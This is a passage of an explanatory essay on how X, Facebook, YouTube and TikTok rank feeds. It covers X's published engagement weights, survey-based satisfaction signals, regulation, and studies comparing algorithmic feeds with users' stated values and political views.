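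Building a model of each participant requires more work from them. The people who finished the food project attended four or five sessions of at least an hour each and were paid $10 an hour. The researchers' year of work must have cost far more than those payments. But once the models exist, they can vote on every later donation without taking up anyone's time.

A platform could avoid the problem of speed by having participants vote on the weights in advance, then using a quick formula to apply them to posts. That would bring back the problem with averages, so participants would also need to see the feeds their weights produce and be able to object. They would have to do this more than once because new kinds of posts appear and people change their minds, which is why Ekstrand and colleagues recommend regular reviews.

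## What platforms optimise

Platform staff now choose the weights that participants would help set if a platform let them vote. X has published the weights its staff chose. Meta, YouTube and TikTok describe their aims more loosely, and leaked documents provide some of the missing detail.

### The weights X published

Twitter (now X) released part of its ranking code in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports a formula that a former Facebook data scientist found in one of the files. It counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75 retweets. A third-party guide, *Engagement Weight Calculator*, gives 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Since 13.5 is 27 times 0.5, the first account may have mixed up likes and retweets. In both accounts, a reply had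 at least 27 times the weight of a like.

By May 2026, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and left the predictions to a model based on Grok, a language model from Musk's AI company. The code became shorter, but Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, quoted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called it less transparent than one might assume. Earlier versions, he said, had openly shown a preference for Musk's posts. Reading the code can't reveal a preference that a model has learned from millions of reactions.

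On 13 August 2026, X added the working weights. Antipov lists these among others:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Following a link out of X | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
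| Reporting the post | −234 |

Many readers wrongly concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day explaining the mistake. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will react in that way, rather than counting likes and reports. On average, the probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.01 to the post's score, and the possible report subtracts about 0.005, roughly half as much.

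The same goes for the top of the table. If people copy links a hundred times less often than they press "like", copying contributes less to a typical score despite having 40 times the weight. So part of each weight adjusts for how rare the action is, and the rest is a judgement about what matters, but we can't work out the size of each part from the table alone.

Within weeks of the publication, Social Media Today nevertheless advised brands that the best way to reach people on X is to write posts that users will share, another example of Goodhart's law.

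### What happens after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a developer who read the August code with AI help, describes the later steps. The model now makes about sixty predictions per post, including how many seconds the viewer will spend on it. Each second has a weight of 0.004. If the model's output is in plain seconds, ten predicted seconds of reading add as much to a post's score as an 8% chance of a like, which is high for an ordinary post.

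X then adjusts the total. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and no post falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Finally, X separates similar posts.

After a complaint about outrage, X raised the weight on replies to friends' posts. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, admits that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, because angry replies brought people more of what had angered them. Bier called the change a "15x boost" and said it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. X has not published the measurements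 behind the claimed reduction in ragebait.

X's basic weights put the posts in the four-post example in the same order as the invented platform did, because both give a reply ten times the weight of a like. In a variation of the example, the friend and the user follow each other, and the user has a 0.5% chance of muting whoever wrote the insult.

| Post | Likes and replies only | With the friend bonus and the risk of muting |
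| --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan insult | 0.425 | 0.131 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| Friend's photo | 0.250 | 0.550 |
| Fact-check | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The photo now ranks first and the insult drops to third. Kendall's tau between this ranking and the one the user asked for rises from −0.67 to 0.33, so a formula that uses only predicted behaviour can get much closer to what a user wants. But the fact-check stays last, because none of these terms rewards accuracy.

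These numbers may already be out of date. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October 2026 Musk announced two changes intended to make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

The code also doesn't show why X chose these weights. Musk has said that the company wants to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", but none of the weights in the table measures regret, except perhaps the one for pressing "not interested". Social Media Today infers from the weight on copied links that X wants its posts to spread outside the app, which is plausible but still a guess.

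### What Meta, YouTube and TikTok disclose

Meta's public descriptions of Facebook's feed list the kinds of predictions it makes, such as whether someone will comment or share, but not their weights, so outsiders depend on leaks for those. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 showed that a like earned 1 point, a reshare 5 and a substantial comment up to 30. Outsiders don't know the current weights. Meta's reports to investors give a better idea of what it counts as success. In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, Meta's rival to X, by 10%.

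TikTok said publicly in 2020 that finishing a long video counts for more than a weak signal such as living in the same country as its creator. An internal document that the *New York Times* obtained in 2021 named retention and time spent as the two measures to optimise to gain more daily users. It also gave a simplified formula that added up predicted likes, comments and playing time, each multiplied by a value. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, but it is five years old, and the company's American business has since changed hands.

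YouTube is the most open about satisfaction. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering there, lists clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes as signals. Goodrow also reports that views immediately fell 20% when YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012. YouTube kept the change, so a company will sometimes accept a large loss on one measure if it believes in another. However, watch time is still a measure of engagement, and it also suited advertisers.

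Together, these documents show that the large feeds rank mainly by predicted behaviour and that their owners closely track use and retention. They don't show that any company optimises only for time spent.

### How a few survey answers score every post

YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five stars. A model trained on these ratings predicts the missing ones.

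The training works roughly like this. For each answer, the platform records $s=1$ if the viewer was satisfied and $s=0$ if not, along with what it knows about the viewer, the video and the visit. The model turns that information into a probability of satisfaction, $\hat s$. Engineers commonly adjust such a model to make the following total as small as possible:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{answers}}\big[s\log \hat s+(1-s)\log(1-\hat s)\big]$$

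If the model gives an 80% chance of satisfaction and the viewer was satisfied, that answer adds 0.22 to the total penalty. If the viewer was dissatisfied, it adds 1.61, because the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. YouTube keeps some answers out of training and uses them to check the model's predictions for people whose answers it wasn't trained on. The model can then predict satisfaction for every viewer and every video.

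Answers from a small fraction of views are useful because the model learns patterns that many people share. If one view in 10,000 produces an answer, a billion views produce 100,000 answers. These might show that people who watch one repair tutorial and leave are usually happy, while people who watch nine celebrity clips in a row often aren't.

Suppose the platform multiplies expected watch time by the predicted chance of satisfaction.

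| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of satisfaction | Valued minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrity feud | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Repair tutorial | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

Ranking by valued watch time instead of watch time moves the tutorial above the feud. A platform could do the same for posts by giving the predicted answer its own weight in the weighted sum.

The method has weaknesses. People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't, in ways the platform can't see. The model also learns mostly from behaviour, so it can wrongly predict that people are satisfied with whatever they watch longest. And the platform chooses the question, so viewers who are asked "Were you satisfied?" answer as consumers rather than as citizens. X also puts surveys in the twelfth slot of its feed, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, but that doesn't mean the answers have much influence.

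### Buttons and plain words

A "not interested" button lets people object without waiting for a survey. X uses each press only to train its model, and the ranking counts the predicted chance that the person will press the button again. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that Nadia will reply to an abusive post about the hostel. That adds 1.5 points to the post's score, and a predicted chance of about 3.5% that she will press "not interested" would cancel it. She could probably train the system to make that prediction if she pressed the button as reliably as she replies.

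Antipov explains that X uses a negative reaction for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed, so reports from a crowd that followed a link from a group chat shouldn't have the same effect. This protects writers from organised attacks, but it also means that the hostel's residents can't do much to change a post's ranking by reporting it after a neighbour has shown it to them.

Such buttons don't always have much effect. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation had more than 20,000 volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their YouTube recommendations. Pressing "not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" about 43%. Mozilla counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the person had rejected. This standard may be stricter than YouTube intended, since someone can dislike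 one cooking video and still like cooking.

Platforms have recently begun to accept requests in ordinary words. In early 2026, Threads began letting users write a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. It then adjusts their feed for three days. YouTube has tested a feed that people shape with written prompts, and Instagram shows users the topics it thinks they like and lets them correct the list. These controls resemble Bonsai and Compass, but they mostly work by topic. If Nadia asked for less about refugees, she would lose her neighbours' arguments for the hostel along with the abuse.

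### Facebook asks which news sources people trust

Twice in the last decade, Facebook put users' judgements about the quality of posts into its ranking. The first time, it used the survey on trust in news sources.

In January 2018 Facebook was under pressure over false news during the 2016 election. Zuckerberg wrote that the company had considered picking reliable sources itself, which it wasn't comfortable doing, and asking outside experts, which probably wouldn't have solved the problem of objectivity. It decided to ask its users. BuzzFeed News soon published the whole survey, which had two questions: whether people recognised a website, and how much they trusted it, with five answers from "entirely" to "not at all".

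Critics mocked Facebook's survey for being so short, but the plan behind it was less naive than its questions. Facebook chose the sample itself, which Epstein, Pennycook and Rand also recommend as protection against organised campaigns. It also looked for sources that were trusted even by people who didn't read them. Suppose 90% of a partisan site's readers trust it, but only 15% of other people who know it do. For a local newspaper, the figures are 70% and 55%. Facebook's rule would favour the newspaper, much as bridging favours a post that both parties like.

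Zuckerberg said the change would shift the balance between news sources without altering the total amount of news people saw. A separate change that month was already expected to cut news from about 5% of the feed to 4%. In May 2018, Zuckerberg told a group of news executives that Facebook was now using the trust data to boost some publishers and suppress others, and that it would increase the data's effect over time.

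The experiment by Epstein, Pennycook and Rand suggests that users' answers to the survey would have been quite good. But Facebook decided how much the answers counted, kept the scores private and didn't say how much they affected a post's ranking, so no outsider could tell whether the survey improved anyone's feed.

### Facebook demotes what people called "bad for the world"

More is known about the second case because employees described it to the *New York Times* in November 2020. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to consider the most widely seen posts bad.

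A Facebook team then trained a model on the answers, as YouTube does with star ratings, to predict which other posts people would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of these visits, which the company calls sessions. An internal summary described the results as good except for the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach".

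Facebook approved the second version, in which the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent didn't fall.

In the example of the four posts, the effect of a demotion depends on its strength. On the original scores, a 70% cut lowers the insult from 0.85 to about 0.26 and moves it from first place to third. A 20% cut lowers it to 0.68, and it stays first. In either case, the company can truthfully announce that it demotes such posts.

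The fall in sessions doesn't establish that users didn't mean what they told the survey, because it fits several explanations. People might have found the feed duller. They might also have had less to be angry about and so less reason to check the replies, which some of them would consider an improvement. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, making a feed less moreish leads to shorter visits and happier users. Facebook could have asked the people in the test whether they were glad of the change, but the published account doesn't include any answers. It does show that the fall in sessions was enough to block a change that the team otherwise thought was good.

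### Does listening to users drive them away?

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Cunningham, Pandey, Sigerson and colleagues, is the best overview of the evidence. It grew out of a day-long workshop with people from industry and universities. The paper defines success largely as retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and its conclusions don't fully support either side of the argument.

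They find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. They also find that adding other signals, particularly measures of a post's quality and surveys about individual posts, can keep more people. Few people use controls over their feeds, but the choices made with those controls agree well with the surveys and quality measures. Changes to ranking can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but they seldom change general satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

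Much of this evidence comes from what companies chose to publish, and a company has more reason to publish a change that helped both users and the business than one it abandoned. I would therefore treat the review as showing that a change can help both, not as an estimate of how often that happens.

In 2017 Facebook began to give the angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. It lowered that weight in steps from 2018 and cut it to zero in 2020. According to documents that the *Washington Post* reported on in 2021, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and were as active as before.

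In a later study, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. The extension could only remove posts, whereas a platform could replace them with something better, so these losses in time and advertising views are probably close to the largest a platform would face.

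### The platforms' case and its limits

The companies can make a good case for engagement. It is plentiful and harder to fake than a stated wish. It is also personal, so it reveals an interest in narrow-gauge railways that no list of 19 or 78 values would include.

Meta and other companies also point out that people say they prefer a feed without an algorithm but then use the chronological version less (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). Academic evidence supports this. In a large experiment with Meta during the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than users who kept the usual feed.

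YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a similar split between light and heavy users. Overall, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest social media users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

The heaviest users of social media, who see the most of the algorithm's work, like it best. This counts against the view that companies force algorithmic feeds on unwilling users, but the poll can't show why heavy users like the algorithm more. They may use social media heavily because the algorithm serves them well, or they may have grown used to it, which is the interpretation in Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026). People who dislike such feeds may also have stopped opening the apps, and so left the heaviest group.

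Age probably explains part of the difference too. In another YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In March 2023, 38% of under-30s had preferred the algorithm. In any case, a six-point lead among heavy users is weak support, and the question asked them to choose between two ways of ordering a feed without mentioning one that follows their values.

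There is also good reason to distrust the companies' own tests, because most of these platforms earn their money from advertising. They show an advertisement every few posts, so they earn more when a person scrolls further, whether or not that person enjoys it. A company that wanted only to please its users would have to give up some of that income whenever they would be happier scrolling less.

Short tests make this worse. Suppose a change immediately cuts visits by 1% but makes people slightly more loyal, so that visits then grow by an extra 0.2% a month. After $n$ months, visits are $0.99\times1.002^{\,n}$ of what they would have been without the change, which reaches 1 after about five months. A team that tests the change for only two weeks sees the loss and drops it.

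Meta's analysts described a similar case in 2022. Facebook had sent some users far fewer notifications, keeping only those they were most likely to care about. At first these users used the app less, but after about a year they were using it more and were more satisfied. If Facebook had stopped the test after a few weeks, it would have concluded that sending fewer notifications reduces use. We don't know whether use would also have recovered under the stronger demotion of posts that were bad for the world, because Facebook replaced it.

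### What the law requires

Governments have begun to take some of these decisions away from companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict traits such as a person's interests or behaviour. Since 2022, China has required services to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

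A right to switch feeds is weak if the option is hard to find. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, but users had to look for it, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep the setting users had chosen.

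The European rule doesn't require chronological order. A list of the posts with the most reactions in the country involves no profiling of the reader, so the engagement-ranked feed that participants in the persona study disliked would presumably satisfy the rule. It is less clear how the rule would treat a feed ranked by a user's own value sliders, since the settings are personal data about what that user wants.

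Australia's government is moving ahead with a plan that goes further by making algorithmic feeds opt-in, so that people would see posts in chronological order unless they asked for something else. Hutchinson suggests that other governments may treat the plan as a trial. Because so few people change their settings, changing the default should affect far more people than adding an option does.

A chronological feed may not be the one users would ask for. In the 2020 election experiment, people with a chronological Facebook feed saw less uncivil language, but more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources. Chronological order stops a company from promoting an insult for the replies it will draw, but a fact-check still comes first only if it is the newest post.

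## How far stated values and platform rankings diverge

Researchers can see what a ranking algorithm changes by comparing its feed with a chronological one, which lists the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. The chronological feed may not be what users want, but it provides a baseline. X offers both a ranked feed ("For You") and a chronological one ("Following"), so much of the evidence on how far real rankings depart from what users say they want comes from X, or from when it was called Twitter.

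### The values X promotes

The most direct comparison is *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that collected posts from both feeds. Quotas matched the sample to the country's mix of ethnic groups, sexes and parties. Participants reported how much each of Schwartz's 19 values mattered to them, and a language model labelled the posts, adjusting for differences in how people read them.

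For each value, Epstein and colleagues estimated whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to get promoted into the For You feed. They call this amplification.

| Group of values | Effect on amplification |
| --- | --- |
| Conservation | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 |

X gave the largest boost to conservation values, especially to posts expressing rule conformity, societal security and tradition. It demoted posts about caring and dependability. In the slider experiment, X's feed had contained plenty of hedonism and stimulation, but the results didn't show whether X favoured such posts or people wrote a lot of them. Both values belong to openness to change, which got a fairly small boost here, so the posts were probably common mostly because people wrote a lot of them.

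To see whether X promotes the values that users hold, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It compares two rankings of the same $n$ items. If $d$ is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here is an invented user with only five values.

| Value | User's ranking | X's ranking | $d^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring | 1 | 4 | 9 |
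| Tolerance | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Societal security | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Achievement | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Tradition | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 144/120, or −0.2. X's ranking and the user's ranking put six of the ten pairs of values in opposite orders, compared with an average of five for a random ranking.

The real results were about this size. The table shows the average correlation between participants' own values and several other rankings of the 19 values.

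| Ranking compared with users' own values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values common in posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | about the same | about the same |
| Values X amplifies | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values users think X amplifies | – | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts users liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts users reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
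| Values in posts users replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but X's selection from those accounts' posts leans slightly against those values. A correlation of −0.150 means that X's ranking and the typical user's put roughly 55 of every 100 pairs of values in opposite orders. This is far from a complete reversal, but it is lower than the score of about zero that a random choice of posts would have produced, even though X's algorithm personalises each feed.

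X's choices matched Democrats' values less well than Republicans', and this held when the team repeated the study. The repeat found a correlation of −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. Because the Republican figure changed sign between the two studies, the safest reading is that X's choices were almost unrelated to Republicans' values and went mildly against Democrats'.

The party gap could arise even if X treats Democrats and Republicans the same, because the researchers appear to have compared every participant with the same 19 amplification figures. If so, Democrats score lower because X promotes tradition and security to everyone, and Republicans care more about those values. An error in one of the 19 figures would then affect every participant's score, and the narrow confidence interval (−0.169 to −0.132) wouldn't reflect it. The measure also leaves out posts from accounts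 the user doesn't follow, although the For You feed includes them.

### Could replies explain it?

It seems odd that an algorithm that learns from people's behaviour should work against their values, because most of the behaviour in the table fits those values well. People liked and reposted things they agreed with, but replies were the exception, at least among Democrats.

Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X weights them heavily. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 likes. If every other interaction counted as one like, the replies in 100 interactions would earn about 184 points and everything else about 93, so replies would account for about two-thirds of the total. Under the weights X published in August 2026, which make a reply worth ten likes, their share would be about 42%.

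Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop:

1. A user sees a post that offends their values and replies to argue with it.
2. The algorithm learns that this user replies to such posts.
3. Because predicted replies earn so many points, it shows the user more of them.
4. The user has more to argue with, and replies again.

Nadia would recognise this. Republicans may be less prone to it because the posts that get the most reactions on X tend to express values closer to theirs, so they have less to confront.

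The loop is plausible, but the study can't establish it because people weren't randomly assigned to reply more or less. Replies also made up only 6.8% of the 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, which is about 65 replies split between the parties. With so few replies, the average correlation was measured at −0.07, but the true value could easily be zero.

Timing is also a problem, because the extension recorded what people did in the 24 hours after it had collected their feeds. Those replies can't have shaped those feeds and can only stand in for earlier habits. People can also reply only to posts they see. If X promoted hostile posts for some other reason, perhaps because they were popular with everyone else, Democrats would end up arguing with more of them even if their replies hadn't caused X to promote them. Ziv Epstein, the lead author, told 404 Media that there may be more right-wing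 content on X, or that Democrats may be quicker to engage with posts they disagree with, and declined to choose between these explanations.

X could test this by ignoring replies when it ranks posts for a random half of its users, then comparing the two halves a month later. Outsiders could pay a random group of users to stop replying for a while. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with a much larger sample.

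Some publicity for the study overstated its findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they like, but the correlations for likes and reposts, which account for most interactions, show the opposite.

### What X said in reply

Nikita Bier responded to the study by saying that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way, citing the extra weight it gives to replies to friends. Bier had an interest in the matter because he was still tied to X. Hutchinson (2026), in *Head of Product at X steps down*, reported that he had left that role less than two weeks before the study came out but was staying on as an adviser.

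Bier also made bigger claims about the change over time. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Bier announced a "small tweak" in July, meant to stop the replies section from feeling like a battleground full of strangers. By August, Bier credited it with a tenfold fall in ragebait.

Giving more points to posts by friends probably does help, because strangers' posts now have more competition for the top of the feed. But replies to strangers keep their usual weight, so a user who argues with strangers still raises the scores of similar posts. The study used data from 2024, so it couldn't measure how much the change has helped.

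Bier's admission that angry replies had fed ragebait is better evidence for the loop than 65 replies, because Bier had run the product. But it doesn't explain why Democrats would suffer more from the loop.

### Do people want the posts they get?

A mismatch in values doesn't prove that people dislike their feeds, since someone who cares deeply about tradition may still prefer to read jokes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues took the simpler approach of asking people about the posts themselves.

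In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed an extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. With the two sets shuffled together, participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. They must therefore have preferred the algorithm's selection of nonpolitical tweets. A company that looked only at the overall average would have missed the lower ratings for political tweets.

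Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. After reading the algorithm's political tweets, people felt worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side. These effects were small, but together they suggest why the tweets were unwelcome.

Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, because they assumed Twitter tested whether its rankings brought people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Yet it did only about as well as chronological order on what people said they wanted, and worse on politics.

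The sample and the task could both have skewed these numbers. Just over half the participants were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, both larger shares than among Twitter users in general. Participants also had to judge about twenty tweets in a row, including ones they would normally scroll past, and some probably got bored.

### What happened when stated preferences set the order

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random.

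This feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets by people on the other political side. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

People's feelings about the two sides were also no better than with the algorithm's feed, or at least the researchers couldn't detect a difference.

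This suggests that people's calmer judgement is not always more broad-minded than their impulses. Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preferences on Facebook reduced people's tendency to see mostly their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics. They suggest that people may favour their own race or religion by a reflex they would rather not act on, but favour their own political side partly by choice. If so, asking people to reflect will not by itself bring them opposing views.

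It is harder to say how much the readers lost. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. If most of the tweets from the other side were insults, readers gave up little by refusing them. They might have welcomed polite arguments from opponents, but the pool may have contained few.

Platforms can also make an easy improvement in how they break ties, which are common because there are only three possible scores. Suppose a user says yes to 12 tweets and the feed has room for ten. The platform can drop the two most hostile ones instead of two at random, and the user still gets ten tweets they asked for. When the researchers broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. This seems to me the most practical result in the paper, though it works only where users are indifferent between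 posts.

Epstein also worries about ranking by values. In the interview with 404 Media, Epstein called feeds in which people see only their own values "a very scary and dark reality", but guessed that many people want variety and would ask for it. The reordering experiment gives some reason to doubt this, although people who rated tweets one at a time could not ask for a mix.

### What people think spreads, and what should

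*People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, an older survey by Rathje and colleagues, asked about social media in general. Its 511 American participants, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, thought that divisive posts, moral outrage, negative posts and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but usually don't.

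These opinions hardly varied with people's politics or how much they used social media. This is useful to a platform choosing a default, which needs to follow a standard most people accept. But agreement at this level is easy, because a Democrat and a Republican can both condemn misinformation while having different posts in mind, and nobody in the survey had to give anything up to get more nuance.

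The survey measured people's beliefs about what spreads, which can be wrong. Participants in the 2024 study of X thought that the algorithm amplified values slightly in line with their own, when it did the reverse. They gave the algorithm too much credit on this measure, even though the public is generally gloomy about platforms. This may be because people think of the worst posts on the internet when asked about social media, but of their own friends when asked about their feed.

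The people who build recommender systems have their own ideas of what a good one does. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 10 practitioners and 20 users of Chinese apps that recommend restaurants and other local services. The interviews covered recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness.

The practitioners and users often meant different things by the same word, such as "fairness." The practitioners had taken steps to protect privacy and earn trust, but the users considered those steps inadequate. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to different aims and expectations, and partly to who holds power.

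The study points to a gap that comparing two rankings would miss. A company can sincerely say that it ranks for quality, measure quality by how often people click, and score well, while its users think the recommendations are poor. However, the study looked at a restaurant app rather than a social media feed, and the researchers had chosen the five values before these interviews.

### Engagement and political opinions

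The possible harm discussed so far is that users get a feed they like less than they might like another. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether the ranking also changes people's political views.

In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The experiment was completed by 4,965 people. Beforehand, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

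Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched also became more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. People didn't change parties or come to dislike the other party more.

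Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. This is probably because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so they still saw those accounts' posts.

The researchers also compared the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed.

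| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, but the algorithm boosted conservative posts more. It also cut news organisations' share of the feed by more than half, which may trouble someone worried about accuracy more than the boost to conservative posts.

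The conservative tilt of X's feed may be a by-product of engagement, or somebody at X may have wanted it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks it was a by-product. On this view, the algorithm promotes whatever draws reactions, and on X in 2023 that happened to be more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues also mention an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. But they accept that the effect may depend on what a platform's owner wants, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

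A company that lets its users' clicks determine the ranking is still taking a political position. Nobody in this experiment asked for a feed that would change their mind about Ukraine. In another country, or on a platform with different users, ranking by engagement might push opinions to the left. Every alternative also involves taking a position, including the chronological feed, which favours whoever posts most often.

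The effect was modest, and it was measured among active users in one country during one summer. It seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure. People who choose a chronological feed may also be unusual in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could explain part of the difference between switching on and switching off.

The experiment also shows a limitation of the other studies of X. Their baseline is posts from accounts that people follow, but the algorithm influences which accounts people follow. After seven weeks with the algorithm switched on, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than they would have otherwise. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore doesn't measure the influence the algorithm has already had on both.

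### Why the gaps can't go on one scale

It is tempting to line these results up and ask which gap is the largest. The numbers don't allow it.

| Study | What it compares | Result | Meaning of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | X's order and the order set by users' sliders | Tau of 0.06 | The orders are unrelated |
| Persona study | Feeds built for a persona and a feed ranked by total engagement | Less overlap than random feeds | The feeds share no posts |
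| Epstein and colleagues | Users' values and the values X amplifies | Correlation of −0.150 | The values are unrelated |
| Milli and colleagues | Ratings of political tweets in the ranked and chronological feeds | −0.18 standard deviations | Users want both sets equally |
| Rathje and colleagues | What people think does and should go viral | Opposite answers for many kinds of post | No single number |

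Zero is a bad result in some rows and a neutral one in others. The difference in ratings between Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds measures whether the algorithm improves on a simple rule, not how close it comes to what people want. If both feeds had been full of political tweets that nobody wanted, the difference would have been zero.

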